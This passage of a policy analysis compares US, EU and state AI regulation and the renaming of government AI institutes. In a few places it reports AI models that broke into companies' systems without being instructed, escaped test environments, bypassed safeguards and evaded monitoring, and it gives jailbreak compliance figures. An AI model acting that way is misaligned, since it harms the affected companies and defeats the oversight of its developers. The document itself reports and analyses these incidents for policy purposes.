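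Trump was also under pressure from the other side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted him to sign the order, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had asked for mandatory tests. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as modest as a federal intervention could be. They argued that without it, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that varied from case to case.

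Trump signed a version of the order twelve days later, on 2 June. The title, the NSA's role and the ban on licensing all came from the leaked draft. The clearest change was a shorter government review period, cut from 90 days to a maximum of 30.

### What section 3 covers

Most of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of computer networks. Its testing process is in section 3 and works as follows:

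1. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building reaches the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that qualifies becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
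5. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Commerce Department's testing centre had agreements with five developers by then, but the department has only a consulting role.

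| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that define the models | Serious risks to security, the economy, or public health or safety, with weapons, hacking and evasion of control as examples | Advanced hacking ability |
| How officials identify a model | Computing power, as an interim measure | A classified test and a decision by the NSA director |
| What developers do | Report training plans and test results, as a legal duty | Offer access if they wish |
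| Biological models | A separate, much lower computing threshold | No separate provision |

Under the 2026 order, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would qualify for testing only if it was also very good at hacking. The same is true of a model that manipulates voters, discriminates against job applicants, speeds up AI research or resists correction by its operators. Hacking skill tends to grow with general ability, so the threshold will probably still cover many of the most capable chatbots. It is much less likely to cover a specialised model trained on DNA sequences, which may be dangerous even if it cannot write code.

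A model's results on biology cannot start the process, but agencies can still look for dangers other than hacking. The order does not end the Commerce Department's own agreements, and section 3 does not prohibit officials from asking a covered model about biology once they have access, although the terms of access may limit how they use it.

*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, compiled by Rosen and O'Brien, collects responses from experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, who broadly welcomed the order. Theo Bearman called the focus on hacking "understandable" but wanted the definition to include CBRN weapons and the automation of AI research. Joe O'Brien pointed to models that companies use only internally. If a developer kept its most capable system for its own research, there would be no release date from which to count back 30 days.

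The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed further ways the process could miss a dangerous model. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review too short. The order also relied on money that Congress had already approved.

The process soon stopped being purely voluntary. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kahn, 2026). Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Officials lifted the controls at the end of June after working with the company for two weeks, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after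 a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Like Biden when he used the Defense Production Act, the department relied on an existing national security law to compel a developer.

### A framework that only participants can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmark and threshold are classified, though the framework itself is not. The administration would still share the framework's details only with companies that took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

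The known purpose of the US federal tests is to measure whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). By the time the tests were finalised, OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic had confirmed three similar break-ins (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

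Critics objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, thought that rules for such an important technology could not be both secret and voluntary. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute pointed out that the public could not judge whether the benchmarks were good, or even relevant. In late August, the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies, though the agency wanted access to all models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

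There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to pass or to fail, but that argument doesn't apply to the list of dangers the tests cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raised the separate problem that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, check the assessments.

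### The senators' request

On 13 October, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Trump's science adviser and to the director of national intelligence, who also chaired a new White House task force on "super intelligence". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes their letter. They described tens of thousands of incidents, which companies and researchers were examining, in which models had escaped restricted test environments, bypassed safeguards or evaded monitoring. They also warned that models were getting much better at finding flaws in software.

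The senators asked for faster work on federal standards, and for enough capacity at the Commerce Department's testing centre and the national laboratories to test models independently for "serious national security risks". They also wanted qualified outside testers. Their request would cover biological weapons and probably loss of control, neither of which can trigger the June process. It would not cover a biased hiring system unless the bias could be presented as a national security threat.

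### The case for a narrow trigger

A defender of the order could argue that hacking ability is easier to measure than biological capability. A model either retrieves the hidden text or it doesn't, whereas the biology trials left a wide gap between a good written plan and success in a laboratory. But hacking tests become less useful as models improve. Mythos scored close to the maximum on two of the public benchmarks that Epoch used, and the British institute expects practice networks without defences to stop distinguishing between the best models, so the NSA will have to keep making its benchmark harder.

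Early access to a strong hacking model is also immediately useful to the government, because agencies can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get anything similar. By contrast, thirty days of access to a model that knows a lot about pathogens would not be enough to produce a vaccine.

Political resistance helps explain what Trump would sign in June, but it is a weaker reason to keep the trigger narrow. Even a voluntary order about hacking nearly failed, and one source told reporters that it was "just something doomers wanted". Listing loss of control in the draft would have made that complaint easier to believe. But the resistance seems to have come mainly from a few executives and advisers with access to the president, while Bannon's group and the two senators all wanted more testing. Adding biology to the definition would also have put little burden on the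 companies, since any developer can decline to take part.

### What Mythos changed

The speed of the response is good evidence that danger changed the government's priorities. Hacking had been a risk category since 2023, and Trump had been in office for more than a year when Anthropic announced Mythos. The models changed that spring, and eight weeks after the announcement, an administration that disliked regulation had an order in place.

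Attention still rose more abruptly than the danger. If Epoch's estimate is right, ordinary progress would have produced a comparable model by about November 2026. Anthropic withheld a product and explained why, which gave officials the sort of dramatic event that, in Kingdon's account, makes people see a condition as a problem to act on. The companies' warnings about biology in 2025 had not led to a comparable order. Those warnings were also harder to check. Software makers could confirm the flaws Mythos found by looking at their own code, but nobody could safely confirm that a chatbot would help make a biological weapon.

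The category probably had more influence on the form of the response. A hacking test measures what a model can do when somebody tells it to attack, and the British institute explicitly told Mythos to. The break-ins that summer raised the separate question of whether a model will attack when nobody has asked it to. An obedient model could score above the NSA's threshold while a weaker one that ignored its instructions scored below it. Similarly, the order's section on crime tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, and it has no obvious application to an agent that breaks in on its own.

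Officials wrote the order in June, before the July incidents, so it could not have taken them into account. They also gave the work to agencies that specialise in hacking, which might have designed a hacking test whatever risk category the order used. The framework they completed in August is better evidence of the category's influence, because it still centred on offensive hacking ability after the first break-ins. But outsiders have not seen the framework, and if it includes tests of what models do without instructions, the case that the category determined the response would be much weaker.

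## Uses or models: what AI laws choose to regulate

Use-based AI laws list applications, such as choosing whom to hire, and give duties to the people who build or run them. Model-based laws cover general-purpose models, identified by their capabilities or the computing power used to train them, and give duties to their developers. The June 2026 order on hacking is model-based because it applies to a model for what it can do, regardless of how customers use it.

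Most dangers fit one kind of law better than the other. Discrimination happens in decisions about particular people, so a law on hiring or lending can address it. Nobody openly sells a product for making biological weapons, so a law that lists applications would miss that danger. Legislators who choose between regulating uses and regulating models are therefore partly choosing which dangers the law will cover.

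### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a use-based law with four tiers, which survive in the final version:

- The Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring.
- High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, must meet requirements on data, testing, documentation and human oversight. So must AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.
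- Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- Other uses, such as spam filters, face almost no new rules.

The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and one model could now write poems, rank job applicants and answer questions about chemistry. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of such models, including reducing risks to health, fundamental rights and democracy. By October, negotiators were discussing stricter rules for the most powerful ones.

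France, Germany and Italy resisted in November. They argued in a joint paper that the risks lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology itself, and proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Parliament's officials reportedly walked out of a meeting over the three governments' opposition. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies lobbied against binding rules on models. The Commission had designed the whole Act around uses before Mistral existed, so the three governments did not invent the argument to protect their companies, though it was convenient for them.

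The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

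### What a computing threshold measures

For a standard language model, training takes roughly six operations for every parameter and every token, a word or piece of a word in the training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold but well under half of the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in Biden's order, a figure three states have since adopted. The Act presumes that this model poses systemic risk, while California does not count it as a frontier model.

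As in Biden's order, computing power is a proxy for capabilities that developers cannot measure before training. California's frontier law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year from January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The review addresses danger less directly, through the requirement that the definitions keep up with technology and science.

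Computing power becomes a worse measure of danger over time. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵ a little over two years later. The count also leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering, although models can often do better by reasoning for longer. Neither the Act nor the state laws have a separate, lower threshold for biological models, as Biden's order did. European officials can designate smaller models individually, but California would have to change its definition to cover them.

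### How discrimination lost its place in the Code of Practice

The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and its preamble mentions bias and discrimination. Independent experts, working with the Commission's AI Office, then drafted a Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply.

The first draft, in November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the experts had moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for developers to consider, and automated AI research had lost its separate heading. The final code of July 2025 specifies four risks that signatories must always assess:

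- CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also go through a structured process to identify any other systemic risks of their models. The code suggests that they consider issues such as non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power. But a developer could follow that process in good faith, conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, and do no further work on it, which it could not do with biological weapons.

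The legal argument for the change was reasonable. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a simple scoring system from 2015 can discriminate just as badly as a frontier model. But people also manipulate one another with basic software, and the change did not apply to manipulation. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were making protection against some serious harms optional.

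This is close to a test of what happens when a risk's label changes but the danger doesn't. Nobody suggested that AI systems had become fairer between November and March, yet developers' obligations became weaker. It is less certain that their work changed. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Signatories send their full risk assessments to the AI Office rather than publishing them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the first list would have led to more tests for bias.

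### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The drafters could reasonably leave most discrimination to the Act's rules on high-risk uses, which require companies to look for it. Those rules were due to apply to recruitment in August 2026. That July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months. The amendments did not defer the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) emphasises. The main dates are now:

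- **2 February 2025:** the original bans.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** the AI Office's full enforcement role, and most transparency duties.
- **2 December 2026:** bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.
- **2 December 2027:** rules for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement.
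- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The delay is weak evidence of how much European legislators cared about discrimination, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and many kinds of businesses had asked for more time. The legislators also added bans on a present harm, sexual images. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Companies therefore have more freedom to look for discrimination before the Act requires them to.

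### Colorado retreats and three states converge

Colorado also retreated from its rules on AI uses, and went further than Europe. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed a law on "high-risk" AI that would have required companies to assess the effects of their systems and take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators then moved its start date from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law, and in April a federal court blocked enforcement while the case was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

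Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original law never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the new bill went from introduction to signature in less than two weeks and passed its final votes by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. It drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. The new law leaves mostly a right to information. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of a full-time post.

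California, New York and Illinois chose to regulate models rather than uses. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before signing SB 53 in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally combined the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million, but legislators adopted California's definition in 2026, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the third law to follow the same template.

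All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
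3. evade the control of its developer or user

An attack in which a hacker closely directs the model does not clearly meet the second condition, however much damage it causes. The model's own conduct matters more here than in Trump's order, under which a model's ability to hack is enough.

The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report what they found about those risks. California's legislators noted that the major developers already did this voluntarily, so the laws partly made existing company practice mandatory.

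| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Report of a critical incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

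The audit is probably the most important difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. The law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer was following its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the auditors check compliance with the law's duties on catastrophic risk, so even a thorough audit could leave out discrimination.

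### A hiring tool under each law

Suppose a small company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model. The tool ranks job applicants, and an employer interviews the top twenty. The tool tends to mark people down for career gaps, which puts many qualified women near the bottom. The model's developer, the toolmaker and the employer would have these duties.

| | Model developer | Toolmaker | Employer |
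|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on models, in force | Documents the model and assesses systemic risks. Under the code it must always assess the four specified risks | None | None |
| EU rules on high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Usually none | Examines its data for bias, tests the tool and designs it for human oversight | Monitors the tool, assigns competent overseers and informs applicants |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Usually none | Describes the tool's intended uses, training data and known limits | Notifies applicants, explains rejections within 30 days and offers corrections and human review |
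| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Assesses catastrophic risks and reports serious incidents | None | None |

Only the toolmaker in the second row must check for bias before anyone applies. In Colorado, the toolmaker must describe "known limitations", so a company that never tested its tool has less to disclose. The model developer is exempt if it did not market the model for such decisions, or did not know that somebody had built it into a hiring tool. A rejected applicant can ask for a trained person to reconsider, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the employer to agree only "to the extent commercially reasonable". *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, also criticizes the law for its numerous exemptions and for not letting people sue under it.

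The three frontier laws don't cover hiring discrimination, however widespread it is. If the same model underlay every hiring tool in America and a million women lost interviews because of it, the laws still wouldn't apply, because the harm wouldn't be physical injury or property damage from a single incident.

Discrimination is still illegal in all these places under ordinary equality law. Colorado's new law makes toolmakers and employers share liability for discrimination according to their fault. It also voids contracts that shift one's liability to the other, which gives both a reason to test the tools. New York City has filled part of the gap since 2023 by requiring an independent bias audit before employers use many automated hiring tools. Chicago may be unable to do the same because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois's frontier law also pre-empts local AI regulation.

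Even the European rules could easily miss the harm done when several employers' tools reject the same qualified person because they share a flawed model. If five employers' tools each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants and their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five tools inherit the same flaw from the same model, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Real tools would fall somewhere in between, since toolmakers adapt models differently. Testing each tool separately would not reveal the problem, because its error rate would be 10 percent in both cases. But no toolmaker has to compare its rejections with anybody else's, and the model developer, which is best placed to notice the pattern, does not have to look for it unless it has identified discrimination as a systemic risk.

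### The case for each object

The argument for regulating uses runs roughly as follows:

1. The same model can be harmless in one use and harmful in another.
2. The people who build and run an application know its use best.
3. Rights and regulators already exist for employment, credit and medicine.
4. Duties should therefore fall on whoever applies the model.

The first premise is true of discrimination but much less true of loss of control. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm did not depend on a customer choosing a high-risk application. Duties on employers and lenders would not reach a thief who steals a model's weights either. The second premise is partly right. An employer knows what the job requires, but the toolmaker may only rent access to the model and be unable to retrain it. Existing rights and regulators are an advantage of regulating uses, but this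 approach also covers thousands of businesses, each with a reason to lobby against a new duty.

People who would regulate models start from the supply chain:

1. A flaw in a popular model can reach every product that other companies build on it.
2. Only the developer can retrain the model or decline to release it.
3. A handful of developers are easier to supervise than thousands of users.
4. The worst harms depend on general capability, which computing power roughly tracks.
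5. Duties should therefore fall on developers of the largest models.

Here the first premise supports regulating more than legislators have accepted, because bias spreads through the supply chain just as dangerous knowledge does. California could have regulated models and still covered bias. The second premise is mostly sound, except for openly released models, which anyone can retrain. But a developer cannot tell whether a tool treats applicants for nursing jobs fairly without knowing how the tool scores them. The third premise is strong. The fourth gets weaker every year as equally capable models become cheaper to train.

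The argument for regulating both uses and models is more persuasive than the argument for regulating either alone. Each company would check what it can, and the developer would give the toolmaker the information it needs to do its part. The AI Act roughly follows this design. New York's frontier law is also compatible with it, since the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* leaves duties under all other laws in place.

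Critics can fairly object that two sets of rules cost more than one, and that each company may assume another has done the testing. The flaw shared by the five hiring tools shows that the second problem is serious. Requiring model developers to test for bias in common uses and give toolmakers the results would solve much of that problem. This would add little to the costs of a company with revenue above $500 million, though the finished tool would still need its own tests.

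### Why rules on models advanced while rules on uses retreated

The same hiring tool is treated differently in Berlin, Denver and Los Angeles, which satisfies one condition of the comparison test but doesn't show that categories caused the differences. Colorado is a useful case because the same governor signed both of its laws and the danger had not obviously changed. The second law replaced the term "high-risk" AI with "automated decision-making technology" and dropped the duty to prevent discrimination. But legislators chose the new term as part of an effort to reduce the duties. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to concerns about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and in Europe's own delay.

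The burden of compliance explains much of the wider pattern. The Colorado law of 2024 would have created work for every employer with a hiring tool, while the frontier laws mainly affect a few rich companies that had already written safety frameworks. California's legislature tried to demand more of those companies in SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill even though it addressed catastrophic risk.

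The worries that state officials reported do not fully explain the spread of the frontier laws either. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports of 18 state AI committees, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61 percent of the reports, and cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm in 13 percent. None discussed AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Many committees were thinking about AI in state services and local economies, which would naturally bring discrimination to mind, and a mention is only a rough sign of priority. Even so, the strongest state law on AI discrimination never took effect, while three states now have laws on the dangers that the committees seldom or never raised.

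## From "safety" to "security": the renaming of government institutes

When Colorado's legislators changed the terms in their AI law, they also changed its duties. It is harder to tell what else changed when governments renamed the institutes that test AI models. Since the start of 2025, Britain has renamed its institute once and the United States has renamed its twice.

Renaming an institute may change only its name, or also its mandate, its resources and its staff's work. A minister can change the name and mandate in a speech. Changes to funding usually have to wait for a budget, and research may continue much as before because scientists want to finish what they have started.

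### Britain rewrites a mandate

Rishi Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, as quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Bias was part of the institute's mandate from the start, even though it was a minor topic at the Bletchley summit that same week.

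Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the name "AI Security Institute" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said the institute's work "won't change", but his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Other parts of Kyle's department would deal with bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

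Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, so Kyle was not simply replacing present harms with catastrophic ones. All his examples involve someone who intends harm. Bias often doesn't, and Stone's theory would predict that it does worse as a policy priority for that reason. The end of the letter fits the theory less well, because Kyle cited the first edition of Bengio's review and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Loss of control therefore stayed within the security institute's mandate, even though it doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

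Critics disliked the new mandate for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that a range of harms might now go unaddressed, because it was unclear who would deal with them if the government's institute did not. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more worried about military AI. The renamed institute would work closely with the defence ministry's laboratory just as AI companies were starting to supply models for military use. Khlaaf feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear these systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to stay separate from industry partnerships. Britain had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day it announced the new name.

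Khlaaf accepts security as the goal but doubts that the arrangement will achieve it, which makes the objection harder for ministers to dismiss than a complaint about dropped topics.

### What British researchers studied afterwards

The institute described its approach to testing in February 2024, a year before the renaming, and published a research agenda in May 2025, three months after it. The two documents allow a rough comparison.

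| Subject | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Misuse | Cyber misuse, and dual-use science |
| Other crime | No heading of its own | Criminal misuse |
| AI that acts on its own | Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems, control and alignment |
| Protections built into models | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Effects on people and society | Societal impacts | Human influence, and societal resilience |
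| Bias | An example under societal impacts | No heading |

The institute kept most of its subjects after the renaming and covered some in more detail than before. Alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, gained a £15 million fund in July 2025. The fund is a considerable commitment to preventing loss of control, although the institute's new name suggests a focus on espionage and crime.

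Bias was the exception. Kyle removed it from the institute's remit, though it had never been a large part of the institute's published work. In its 2024 document, the institute reported asking a language model for careers advice on behalf of similar teenagers with richer or poorer parents, and the model recommended different careers. But the institute's first results on leading models, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous tasks and safeguards. When the name changed, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start.

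Research on persuasion and emotional reliance is hard to reconcile with the new name. Five months after the renaming, Hackenburg and colleagues published a persuasion experiment in which the institute's researchers played a leading part. In the experiment, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Officials could call this security research because a hostile government might use such a model on British voters.

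That explanation does not work for emotional reliance, because nobody is attacking anyone when a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening. In December 2025, the institute published a survey of about 2,000 British adults. A third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4 percent did so every day. The institute also looked at what users of AI companions wrote online when the service went down, and some described feeling anxious or sleeping badly.

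The institute's social science work probably continued because the word "security" was never a strict limit. Kyle explicitly excluded bias and free speech, and bias disappeared from the headings. He did not exclude emotional reliance, which kept its place despite having little to do with security. In Britain, the written exclusion seems to have mattered much more than the name. The social scientists may instead have been finishing projects planned under the old name, which could explain the persuasion experiment but is less convincing for work published ten months after the change and under a heading in the new agenda.

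### "Demonstrable risks" in Washington

The American institute, which President Biden's administration set up inside the standards agency NIST, had focused on security even more than the British one. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The published results covered biology, hacking and software development, but not discrimination.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, complains of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". It nevertheless gives the centre a mandate that is mostly about national security. CAISI was to:

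- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and act as their main contact in the government
- evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments

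The last task differs most from the old institute's purpose, because it requires a body that measures risks to argue against other countries' ways of reducing them.

In June 2025, "demonstrable" did not describe the listed dangers very well. The evidence on biological weapons was still inconclusive, whereas researchers had demonstrated bias in systems that companies and governments were already using. The word probably served more to exclude speculative dangers such as loss of control than to rank risks by the strength of the evidence. However, "such as" left the centre some freedom to study dangers that were not listed.

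NIST had begun to change its vocabulary before Lutnick's announcement. It ran a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups that helped the institute with its research. In March 2025, the magazine Wired reported that a revised agreement for members no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness among the skills they were expected to contribute. The agreement instead made reducing "ideological bias" a priority, so "bias" now referred to a model's politics rather than to unfair treatment of women or minorities. NIST later removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name.

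Much of the centre's technical work continued after the renaming. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes joint tests with the British institute that led both companies to fix security problems. NIST wrote in September 2025 that the centre had been helping American developers in this area "for the last year", so the work began under Biden. The two institutes also kept working together after both had dropped the word "safety" from their names.

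The evaluations of Chinese models were new. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards. The figure for comparable American models was 8 percent. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. President Trump's AI Action Plan had explicitly asked for this kind of research two months earlier, which explains the change in work better than the institute's new name does.

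### A third name and a halt in publication

By November 2026 the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was also in serious trouble, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. Two former officials told the reporter anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

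The centre had also stopped publishing its findings about how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some critics feared officials might alter or suppress results to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

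The centre lost its directors and stopped publishing before the end of September, when Trump ordered the government to adopt the term "super intelligence", so the third name does not appear to have caused these changes.

On 24 November, the centre released a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for instance to plan an attack. The institute had also drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful models under Biden, so the centre was returning to a familiar subject with new vocabulary. A testing guide can help a company design a good experiment, but the public would still need the results to know whether any model is dangerous.

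### Artificial intelligence becomes "super intelligence"

Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. It told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about a week earlier, Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that he then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior". "Super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

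The order did not change what the law covers. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that it uses the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves old regulations and contracts unchanged. Federal officials may therefore have to use the term "super intelligence" for a program that predicts late deliveries. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

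Agencies still moved quickly. The day after the order, NIST edited its nine-year-old web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which now describes ordinary work on testing and standards as "super intelligence efforts". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports that top NASA officials pressed staff to speed up changes to the agency's communications and digital systems, which worried some employees. Five days after the order, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* also applies the term retroactively, listing a July 2025 order on exporting American AI technology under the heading "The American SI Stack".

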